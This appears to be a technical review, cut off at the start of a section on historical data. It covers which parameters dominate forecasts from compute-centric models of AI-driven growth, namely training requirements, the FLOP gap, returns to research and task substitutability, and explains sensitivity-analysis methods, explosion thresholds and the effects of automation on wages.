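# Which parameters dominate outcomes in models of AI-driven growth: training requirements, the link from compute to tasks, and returns to research

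## How the models turn computing power into growth, and how their parameters are ranked

Compute-based growth models estimate how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could take over human work and how much faster the economy would grow as a result. They assume that what an AI system can do depends mainly on how much computation its developers use to train it. The models use a forecast of computing power to calculate when AI could perform every task in the economy and how output would change until then.

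Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, which summarizes his approach, gives a median of about three years for this transition, with half a year as an aggressive case and 16 years as a conservative one. It describes all of these conclusions as very tentative. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts a mechanism similar to Davidson's inside a standard economic model of saving and investment.

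Such spreads come from the inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the parameter sensitivity of compute-centric models extreme, and argues that uncertain assumptions about the automation of research dominate the output of Davidson's model. An input dominates only if the result is both highly sensitive to it and its value is poorly known.

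### From spending to output and back

The models start with companies' spending on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. Modellers count the resulting computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on the Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI training, buys roughly 10^18 operations a year.

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them, relative to a base year. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, the effective compute of every existing chip doubles. The studies that Epoch AI draws on find that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. A better algorithm increases the effective compute of all existing chips, whereas a better chip design helps only those who buy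 new ones.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimates that effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, per year in the decade before its publication. Rising budgets contributed about 0.5 OOM of that, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper computation 0.1. For the years in which AI takes over most tasks, the deck assumes total growth of 1.3 OOM per year. The contribution from spending falls to 0.3 as budgets and chip supply run into limits, and the contribution from algorithms rises to 0.8 because AI does part of the research.

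The second link runs from effective compute to tasks. Developers can use computation to train a system or to run it. In GATE, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do at all, and the computation left for running the trained system determines how many "digital workers" the economy can put on each of those tasks. The number of digital workers on a task is the computation assigned to it divided by the amount that replaces one human worker. A system can also make up for modest training by computing longer on each problem. Epoch AI assumes that it takes one to two OOMs of extra running computation to replace one OOM of training, and that this substitution stops working after a few OOMs.

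In an ordinary growth model, investment can add machines but not people, so there are fewer workers for each machine and growth levels off. Automation loosens that limit. Once AI can perform a task, investors can add labour for it by buying chips. As the share of such tasks approaches 100%, labour as a whole becomes something the economy can accumulate, like capital.

The last link completes the feedback loop, since higher output leaves more to spend on chips and research. Davidson's framework has two more loops that can operate before the economy grows. AI that automates part of chip design makes computation cheaper, and AI that automates part of algorithm research improves algorithms. In GATE, hardware and software research depend only on spending, so its feedback passes through investment. Neither model treats training data as a separate input that could run short. The slide deck also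 lists the assumption that firms use AI as soon as they have developed it.

### The quantities that set the pace

The speed of this feedback loop depends on a few parameters. The first is the training requirement, T, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform essentially all the tasks in the model. Epoch AI sets T to 10^36.5 FLOP by default and allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. GATE starts in early 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the default is almost 11 orders of magnitude higher. Better algorithms help close this gap because T is measured in effective compute.

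T sets only the point at which automation is complete. The path to that point depends on the automation function, which is the assumed curve from effective compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. Epoch AI uses a simple function in which the share stays at its initial level, 10% by default, until effective compute reaches a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points.

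The length of the sloping stretch is the FLOP gap, the number of OOMs between the point where automation begins in earnest (20% of tasks for Davidson) and full automation. The slide deck's median is about 3.5 OOMs. It gives two arguments for a gap of only one or two OOMs. Brain size seems to have a large effect on intelligence in humans and animals, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can make a system much more capable, and it is hard in practice to automate just a fifth of someone's job. The arguments for a gap of four to eight OOMs are that an economy contains a huge variety of tasks and that AI suits some of them much better than others.

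Then there are the returns to research, r, which govern how quickly effective compute grows for a given effort. Two kinds of diminishing returns enter. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress; the exponent λ expresses this, and Epoch AI sets it at 0.4 for labour. Ideas also get harder to find as efficiency rises, which the exponent φ expresses, at 0.32 for software. In symbols:

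growth rate of efficiency ∝ (research input)^λ × (efficiency)^−φ

If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of the input must equal φ times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r = λ/φ is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. For software, r is 1.25 when the input is measured in labour but 0.44 when it is measured in money. The second figure is lower because Epoch AI assumes that 1% more money yields only about 0.35% more effective research labour, which reduces λ to 0.14.

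The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task replaces another in production, and so determines how much partial automation raises output. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit total output. Epoch AI's GATE model sets ρ = (σ − 1)/σ at −0.65 by default, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. If AI supplied unlimited labour on half of the tasks in an economy where humans had done everything, with workers staying in their current tasks and the capital stock fixed, output would double under GATE's default settings. More computation would not raise it again until AI learned another task. If AI supplied unlimited labour on nine tenths of tasks, output would rise tenfold. The maximum output grows without limit only as the share of tasks that still need humans approaches zero.

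### Methods for ranking the inputs

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis, two tasks that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a prediction is. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty, and it makes sense only after the uncertainty has been estimated.

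The simplest method is one-at-a-time analysis, which *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* identifies as the most popular in the literature. The analyst sets every parameter to its central value, moves one of them to the low and high ends of its range, records how the result changes, and returns that parameter to its central value before moving on to the next. The method is appealing because any change in the result must come from the one parameter that moved.

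The method misses interactions, in which the joint effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. The slide deck's numbers provide an example. Its median case has a gap of 3.5 OOMs and progress of 1.3 OOMs a year, so the transition takes 2.7 years. Widening the gap to the conservative 8 OOMs gives 6.2 years, and slowing progress to the conservative 0.5 OOMs a year gives 7 years. Making both changes gives 16 years, more than twice the longest estimate from either change alone. The interaction arises because the model divides the gap by the speed of progress, and models of AI-driven growth contain many such products and ratios.

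The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible combinations of inputs as a cube with the central case in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every point tested lies on or inside a sphere that touches the faces. With three inputs, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. GATE has several times that many parameters. Unless a model is linear, then, moving one input at a time gives little information about most of the cases that the model's assumptions allow.

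Monte Carlo analysis can cover combinations of extreme values because it varies all the uncertain inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drew six inputs 200,000 times to see how often AI research would accelerate itself with the stock of chips held fixed. The runs form a distribution of outcomes that shows how uncertain the model's output is, which is the aim of uncertainty analysis. Working out how much each input contributes to that uncertainty takes another step.

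The first-order Sobol index supplies it. Pick an input and fix it at some value, let everything else vary, and take the average outcome. Do the same at many other values of that input. If the averages differ a lot, the input matters. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the outcome:

S = Var(E[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the outcome and x the input. Put differently, it is the share of the variance that one would expect to vanish if one learned x exactly. A value of 0.7 means that perfect knowledge of this one number would, on average, remove 70% of the variance. The calculation costs more than a plain Monte Carlo run. A common scheme draws two independent samples, builds a hybrid sample for each input by swapping in one column, and ends up running the model N(d + 2) times for d inputs and samples of size N.

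An input with a low first-order index can still affect the outcome through its interactions with other inputs. Suppose that the outcome is the product of two inputs, each as likely to be positive as negative. Learning either one leaves the average outcome at zero, so both first-order indices are zero, even though the two inputs together fully determine the outcome. In Tadepalli's model, the six first-order indices add up to only about 0.61, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. An input's total index includes its first-order index and all the interactions in which it takes part. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that the total index does not show which interactions those are.

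An input's first-order share depends as much on the range assigned to it as on how the model responds to it, and in this field the range is often a guess. Epoch AI, for example, calls its ceiling on software efficiency highly speculative and varies it from a 50-fold to a 100-million-fold improvement over 2025. Saltelli and colleagues, following the econometrician Edward Leamer, warn that modellers may also "massage" their input ranges when an honest analysis would produce an embarrassingly wide result. They want auditors to check whether anyone has shrunk or inflated the ranges.

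The standard decomposition of variance requires independent inputs, and analysts often assume independence for simplicity or expediency, according to *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018). When inputs are correlated, the results can be hard to interpret. For the sum of two equally uncertain inputs with correlation ρ, the formulas give each input a share of (1 + ρ)/2 and their interaction a share of −ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, each input gets 75% and the interaction gets −50%, which can't be a portion of the variance. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) notes that the first-order index, correctly computed, still identifies the input for which learning the exact value would reduce the variance most.

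GATE's research exponents, λ and φ, are linked because Epoch AI calculated φ for hardware from a value of λ and an estimate of r based on historical data, rather than estimating φ directly. If each exponent is drawn independently from its permitted range, a λ of 0.0625 could be paired with a φ of 1, or a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.01, and returns to money could be anywhere between 0.06 and 100. The historical range behind the default is 4.3 to 7.1, with labour as the input. In a Monte Carlo analysis that sampled the exponents independently, returns to research would appear to dominate, but much of that dominance would come from combinations that the data rule out.

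Sobol indices divide the uncertainty in a model's output among its parameters, so they don't measure uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. Epoch AI acknowledges that running GATE across plausible parameter values cannot fully address the model's structural limits. It describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts whose numbers are much less reliable than the qualitative dynamics.

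### A worked timeline

This illustrative example uses round numbers and, unlike Davidson's model and GATE, a constant growth rate. Effective compute in the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and grows by 1 OOM a year. The training requirement is 10^36 FLOP and the FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, so substantial automation begins at 10^32 FLOP.

The distance from the start to T is 36 − 25.7 = 10.3 OOMs. At 1 OOM a year, full automation arrives after 10.3 years. Automation begins 4 OOMs earlier, after 6.3 years, and the transition lasts 4 years. If it runs from 20% to 100% of tasks along a straight line, AI takes over a further 20 percentage points of the economy's tasks each year. In general, with g for the growth rate in OOMs per year:

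- start = (distance to T − gap) / g
- end = distance to T / g
- duration = gap / g

A one-at-a-time analysis then looks like this:

| Change from the central case | Automation begins (years) | Full automation (years) | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| T up 2 OOMs, to 10^38 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| T down 2 OOMs, to 10^34 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Gap of 5.5 OOMs | 4.8 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
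| Gap of 2.5 OOMs | 7.8 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| Growth of 1.2 OOMs a year | 5.3 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| Growth of 0.8 OOMs a year | 7.9 | 12.9 | 5.0 |

Changing T shifts the start and end dates by the same amount, so the duration stays the same. Changing the gap alters the start date and the duration but not the end date. Only the growth rate affects all three. Slower growth delays full automation by 2.6 years, while an equal increase in the growth rate brings it forward by 1.7 years.

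To rank the inputs, one has to combine these responses with a judgement about how uncertain each input is. For small or moderate uncertainties and independent inputs, a standard approximation does the job:

variance of the outcome ≈ sum over inputs of (slope² × variance of the input)

The slope is the change in the outcome per unit change in the input, measured at the central case. For the end date, one more OOM in T delays it by one year, so the slope is 1. The slope for growth is minus the distance divided by g², or about −10.3, so each extra 0.1 OOM a year brings the end date forward by roughly one year. If the standard deviation is 2 OOMs for T and 0.2 OOMs a year for growth, T contributes (1 × 2)² = 4 to the variance and growth contributes (10.3 × 0.2)² ≈ 4.2. Each accounts for about half of the variance, and the end date has a standard deviation of 2.9 years.

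A standard deviation of 2 OOMs is a fair description of current uncertainty about T, though perhaps slightly low, since a variable spread evenly on a log scale over GATE's range from 10^33 to 10^41 would have a standard deviation of 2.3 OOMs. If a more confident modeller halved it to 1 OOM, T's contribution to the variance would fall from 4 to 1, or about 19% of the total. Growth would then contribute about four times as much as T, although the model itself would be unchanged. Doubling the uncertainty about growth while leaving T at 2 OOMs would give T the same 19% share, but the standard deviation of the end date would be 4.6 years instead of 2.3.

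The choice of outcome matters just as much. With a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs for the gap, and the original values for the other two inputs, the shares are:

| Input (standard deviation) | Start of automation | Full automation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (2 OOMs) | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| FLOP gap (1.5 OOMs) | 29% | 0% | 78% |
| Growth (0.2 OOMs a year) | 20% | 51% | 22% |

The gap is the main parameter to study for predicting how much time society will have to adjust, but it can be ignored for predicting the date when AI will be able to do everything. Two modellers who disagree about which parameter dominates may therefore be predicting different things.

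The approximation is linear, so it omits interactions, but these are small in this example. If growth is log-normally distributed with a relative spread of 20%, an exact calculation shows that the interaction between T and growth accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the end date.

Correlation between T and growth is a bigger problem. T is measured in units of base-year algorithms, so a researcher who thinks today's algorithms are very wasteful might well expect both a high T and rapid progress, and the two errors would partly cancel. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the end date by about half, lowering the standard deviation from 2.9 years to 2.0.

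How a parameter is expressed can also change the ranking. GATE specifies the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest initial training run and T, 0.55 by default, rather than in OOMs, so a higher T automatically widens the gap. If the example uses this convention, with a fraction of 0.39 to reproduce the central case and an equivalent uncertainty, T goes from explaining none of the duration to explaining about 17% of it.

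The full models first drop the assumption of constant growth. If growth speeds up from 1 to 1.3 OOMs a year once automation begins, in line with the slide deck's figures, then with a gap of 4 OOMs full automation arrives after 9.4 years instead of 10.3. It arrives after 8.9 years if the gap is 6 OOMs and after 9.8 if the gap is 2. A wider gap now makes full automation arrive sooner, because useful AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up the research that leads to full automation. The zero in the middle column of the table therefore no longer holds.

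## Theory: which parameters the equations alone make decisive

Some parameters matter because the equations behave differently on either side of a critical value. Near that value, a small error in the parameter can change the model's prediction from steady to explosive growth, or from rising to collapsing wages. Several of these critical values can be found with algebra alone.

### Research that enlarges its own workforce

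Write S for the efficiency of algorithms, I for research input and θ for a constant that sets the overall pace. The law of progress given earlier then reads

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

If companies expand their research staff by a steady percentage each year, progress speeds up while the growing staff outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and slows in the opposite case, until the two balance. Efficiency growth therefore settles at r times the growth rate of research input, where r = λ/φ. As long as humans do the work, this rate is simply proportional to r. If research staff grows by 20% a year, efficiency grows by 16% a year when r is 0.8 and by 25% when r is 1.25.

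Now let AI do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that needs half as much computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for I gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − φ)

If λ is larger than φ, so that r exceeds 1, each improvement adds more researchers than the next one needs, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the pace stays constant. If λ is smaller, progress slows permanently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three cases and adds that the acceleration lasts only while r stays above 1.

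Epoch AI's values for software research labour are 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for φ. The exponent λ − φ is then 0.08, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.08), or about 0.95, times as long as the one before. If φ is 0.5 instead, the exponent is −0.1 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year in every case.

| | φ = 0.32 (r = 1.25) | φ = 0.4 (r = 1) | φ = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
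|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.95 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Years to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.9 | 10 | 13.9 |
| Years to 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 12.4 | 20 | 41.8 |
| Long run | Infinite after 18.5 years | Steady growth | Ever slower growth |

Over the first ten doublings, the three columns seem to differ only in speed. But the ratio between successive doubling times compounds. In the first column, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings fit into 18.5 years. In the last column, the total waiting time grows without limit. A small change in r near 1 can therefore determine whether progress ever explodes.

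Efficiency cannot actually become infinite, and the threshold matters less the closer the physical limit is. If algorithms could improve only another 50-fold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would reach that limit after 5.0 years with φ at 0.32 and after 6.7 years with φ at 0.5. An r above 1 would then make little practical difference.

The ratio also does not determine how strong the acceleration is, which depends on the difference λ − φ. Doubling both exponents, to 0.8 and 0.64, keeps r at 1.25 but shortens the time until efficiency becomes infinite from 18.5 years to 9.5. A sensitivity analysis that varies only r, without specifying which exponent changes, therefore does not determine the speed.

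One can estimate r from history by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research input has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this conventional method and argues that limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay the explosion the method predicts. The method applies a ratio observed under fairly steady growth to a situation in which the workforce multiplies within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research away from steady growth among the quantities that still need measuring. If research also needs computation for experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits part of the input, and λ/φ has to exceed 1 by some margin for an explosion to occur.

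### The ceiling set by tasks that still need people

The threshold assumes that AI does all of the research. If AI does only part of it, the elasticity of substitution, σ, becomes the decisive parameter. Its effect is easiest to see in the economy as a whole.

Let f be the share of tasks that AI can perform, and suppose it supplies unlimited labour on them. The labour composite, meaning the combined amount of work done on all tasks, is

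composite = [average over tasks of (work on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks towards zero as the work on it grows without limit. The automated tasks drop out of the sum, and the human tasks alone determine the result. If everyone stays in the task they had before, the composite rises by a factor of

(1 − f)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour. The composite rises by that factor again, which makes the ceiling

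(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Epoch AI models the two extremes in GATE, where displaced workers either move smoothly into the remaining tasks or leave the labour force permanently. At GATE's ρ of −0.65 (σ of about 0.61), unlimited AI on half of the tasks raises the composite 2.9-fold if displaced workers leave and 5.8-fold if they move. On 90% of tasks, the gains are 35-fold and 345-fold. All of these gains exceed the rises in GATE's output given earlier, because a fixed capital stock limited output in that case.

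The assumption about workers thus changes the ceiling by a factor of 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. The effect of σ can be far larger:

| σ | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 35 | 345 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

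With mobile workers, moving σ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the ceiling by 8 when AI can do half of the tasks and by 1,000 when it can do nine tenths. Because the effect of σ depends so strongly on the share of tasks AI can do, varying one parameter at a time around a case of modest automation would understate how much σ matters. At full automation, σ no longer matters because no task is scarce.

A ceiling of 345 also matters little unless AI labour is abundant enough to approach it. Suppose there are ten AI workers for every human, all workers can move between tasks, and σ is 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the composite rises 4.3-fold, most of the way to its ceiling of 5.8. If AI can do 90% of them, the composite rises only 11-fold, and even a thousand AI workers per human would raise it only about 200-fold. At modest levels of automation, the human tasks limit the total and more chips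 add little. The supply of chips becomes the tighter limit near full automation, so σ has less effect on the outcome well before the ceiling disappears.

The economic argument behind these formulas comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which applies an observation by the economist William Baumol to AI. Baumol observed that activities whose productivity rises quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, while those that are hard to improve come to dominate the economy. Agriculture is the standard example. Machines multiplied what a farm worker could produce, but farming became a small part of the economy, so overall growth did not rise to match farming's productivity growth. On this view, the tasks that are essential and hard to improve determine how fast the economy grows.

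Their argument also implies a growth rate. If a constant fraction, m, of the tasks that still need people is automated each year, the ceiling with mobile workers grows at a rate of m/(1 − σ). With m at 1% a year and σ at 0.5, that is 2% a year, close to the historical pace of growth in rich countries. Automation can therefore continue indefinitely, and cover almost all tasks, without growth accelerating. Growth speeds up only if m rises or the last human task is automated.

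Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. They call the remaining human tasks "weak links". Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly, because slowly improving labour still limits total output after machines have taken over most tasks. So an economy can pass the r > 1 threshold for an explosion under full automation and still be held back by weak links for decades. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, which has almost the same mechanics, both the efficiency of AI and the share of research tasks it can do must increase fast enough.

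### Whether the last task ever falls

How quickly machines take over human tasks depends on how the difficulty of those tasks is distributed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds its model around that distribution. It breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, interpreted as the amount of computation a machine needs to perform each task. The maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do every task that humans can.

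Whether full automation arrives then depends on the upper end of the complexity distribution. If complexity is bounded, the advancing frontier passes the hardest task at a definite date, so a finite training requirement, T, exists. In Korinek and Suh's version, the share of tasks left to humans falls linearly to zero over time, much like the automation function in GATE. If complexity instead follows a Pareto distribution, which has an infinitely long tail, exponential progress automates a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. Full automation then never arrives, and the result is the steady growth found by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

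Korinek and Suh take a bound on task complexity seriously because the human brain has finite computational capacity, so the tasks humans can perform should have a maximum complexity too. A long tail could still exist because society may refuse to hand over the work of priests, judges or lawmakers even when machines could do it. Past automation can hardly settle whether there is a bound or a long tail, since two distributions may agree on the easiest 80% of tasks and differ completely in the tail.

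Wages depend on whether labour is still scarce relative to capital. Let K/L be the amount of capital per unit of labour, both measured by how much work they can do. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

share of automated tasks < (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Beyond that share, so few tasks need people that some workers end up doing jobs that machines do equally well, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. This happens at 50% automation with equal amounts of capital and labour, and at 91% with ten times as much capital as labour. The threshold does not depend on σ, but σ affects how high wages climb beforehand. The highest possible wage follows the same formula as the ceiling for mobile workers, (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the productivity level. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per unit of labour and a σ of 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines can do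 about four fifths of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

More capital can delay the switch, so the path of wages comes down to a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it, all with a σ of 0.5 and with 61% of tasks automated at the start:

| Scenario | Distribution of difficulty | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Long tail; human share shrinks 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
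| Baseline AGI | Bounded; full automation in 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded; full automation in 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many easy tasks, then a long tail | Early surge, then slower automation | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which retells the four scenarios for a policy audience, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them. That is true of whether growth takes off. The 18% itself has another origin. Once machines can do everything, output grows at

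(productivity of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / η

where η measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption over time. Korinek and Suh's values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18. Raising the productivity of capital from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift growth to 23% a year, with no change in anything to do with AI. So the shape of task difficulty decides whether the economy reaches the fast regime, and ordinary economic parameters decide how fast that regime is.

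The long-tailed case also has two critical values for how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, 9% and 18% a year. Below 9%, automation is slower than capital accumulation and limits wage growth, so wages grow at m/(1 − σ), or twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, capital accumulation is the limit, and faster automation makes wages grow more slowly. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up, and wages fall to the return on machines and stay there, even though some tasks always remain for people. The 9% threshold is (1 − σ) times the 18% growth rate, so σ matters in this case.

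Even a thick tail in the distribution of task complexity does not protect wages if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10% of output in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Diminishing returns to capital eventually stop investment, so even slow automation overtakes capital accumulation. Most compute-based models leave out the fixed resource's share of output or switch it off by default, although it can reverse the result for wages.

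### Feedback between sectors

The returns threshold treats software research as a closed loop. Opening the loop changes the threshold, often by a lot.

Korinek and Suh take a first step by letting AI automate research and production together. Technology raises output, people save part of the output as capital, and some of that capital does research. In the notation used here, with λ equal to 1, growth becomes explosive when

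(automated share of research) / [(1 − automated share of production) × φ] > 1

The formula multiplies three effects that form a loop. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − automated share of production) per cent. A 1% rise in capital raises research input by the automated share of research, in per cent, and a 1% rise in research input raises technology by 1/φ per cent. If φ is 2, which makes r only 0.5, and AI does 30% of research tasks, the threshold is reached when 85% of production is automated. As production approaches full automation, 1 − automated share of production approaches zero, so any automated share of research above zero is enough.

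This conclusion depends on a simplifying assumption. Korinek and Suh set σ to 1 to keep the algebra tractable, which removes the ceiling that unautomated tasks would otherwise impose. They also expect fixed resources to slow such an explosion eventually. In a review of the literature on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

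*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. It distinguishes a technological loop, in which advances in one sector help research in others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of other research produces a singularity (unbounded growth) within six years.

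A simplified example with two sectors shows how so small a share can matter. Let software and hardware research both use AI labour, and let spending on chips stay constant, so that better hardware gradually expands the stock of computation. If σ is 1, progress accelerates when

(automated share × r) for software + (automated share × r) for hardware > 1

If software research is fully automated and has an r of 0.8, the software loop fades out on its own. Suppose hardware research has an r of 5, which is within the historical range that Epoch AI uses. Automating 5% of it then contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which raises the sum from 0.8 to 1.05. Each further percentage point of hardware automation adds as much as raising the software r by 0.05. In a model with several loops, the automated share of hardware research can therefore matter more than the software r, which seemed decisive when software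 was considered alone.

Complementarity between tasks weakens this example considerably. With a σ of 0.61 and mobile researchers, unlimited AI on 5% of hardware research tasks raises research input by at most 14%, after which the loop adds nothing until AI can do more tasks. The automated share therefore has to keep rising, and Davidson and colleagues state that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept the theoretical point but note the lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much they would constrain progress.

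A related essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, gives rough odds that each of three loops, considered alone, can sustain acceleration: about 50% for software, about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. These are judgements supported only by qualitative reasons. The loops more likely to sustain themselves are also slower, a trade-off that the threshold does not capture. Software improvements can be used in research almost at once, while new hardware has to wait for factories.

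### Agents that can reach only some discoveries

All of these models describe the state of technology with a single number per sector. This implies that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one, and that any improvement helps with every later improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question both implications. They represent the undiscovered improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. A human can eventually reach any apple, while an AI agent picks faster but only up to a certain height.

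Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on humans and agents, and q_H and q_A the rates at which a unit of spending finds apples. The share left on the tree is

h · e^(−q_H·x_H − q_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−q_H·x_H)

Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. However many agents a company runs, they cannot find the share 1 − h of improvements, which require humans or a better agent. The cheapest plan is to use agents first and switch to humans once the marginal returns are equal.

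With the formula, we can compare making agents cheaper with extending their reach. Suppose that agents find apples ten times as fast as humans for the same money and can reach half of them. At the switching point, 56% of the apples remain. Making the agents another ten times cheaper lowers this to 51%, while raising their reach from 50% to 80% at the original cost lowers it to 22%. Reach matters much more than cost in this range, which is the reverse of the pure returns model, where cheaper AI researchers are the only source of acceleration.

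A new agent therefore gives a one-time jump. After it has made its share of the improvements, human effort reduces the remainder at the same proportional rate as before. Cunningham and Shetty, of the AI evaluation organization METR, see signs of this pattern. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, a new optimizer called Muon, devised by humans, cut training time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI systems gained about 1% each. In a separate project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together gave an 11% improvement. These examples date from March 2026 or before, and agents have improved a good deal since, so they are better evidence for the shape of the model than for any present value of h.

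Self-improvement remains possible, because an agent's discoveries can extend its own reach. Cunningham and Shetty express the condition in terms of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model can complete with a given probability. Progress sustains itself if each doubling of the time horizon lets agents improve the next generation by more than one doubling. This condition resembles r > 1, but whether it holds depends on the density of discoveries just beyond the agents' current reach. A historical r may be a poor guide to that density, because it was measured while humans were drawing on the whole range of possible discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty call the dynamic version of the model "just a proof of concept", and it leaves out the computation that experiments need.

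### Why the thresholds give no dates

These conditions don't determine how long the changes take. The constant θ, which sets the speed of research, cancels out in the derivation of r, so two economies with the same r can reach a given level of efficiency decades apart. The example gave software doubling times in years only because it assumed that the first doubling took one year. Korinek and Suh likewise assume full automation in 5 or 20 years, following a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and derive what happens to output and wages along the way. Davidson and colleagues needed a simulation to get their figure of six years.

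The thresholds describe the long-run direction of growth, but a large temporary surge can matter more. Suppose efficiency had been doubling once a year and automation suddenly makes research input 100 times as large. With λ at 0.4, the pace of progress jumps by a factor of 100^0.4, or about 6.3. If φ is 0.5, r is 0.8 and the pace starts to fall at once. Yet it takes almost 27 further doublings, a hundred-million-fold improvement, before progress is as slow as it was before automation, and those doublings take less than 12 years. With φ at 0.32, the same doublings would take a little over two years. An r below 1 rules out unending acceleration but still allows decades' worth of progress in a few years, depending on the size of the initial jump and how close the limits to efficiency are.

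## Historical data: how much progress hardware and software research buys

Economists usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input over a past period.

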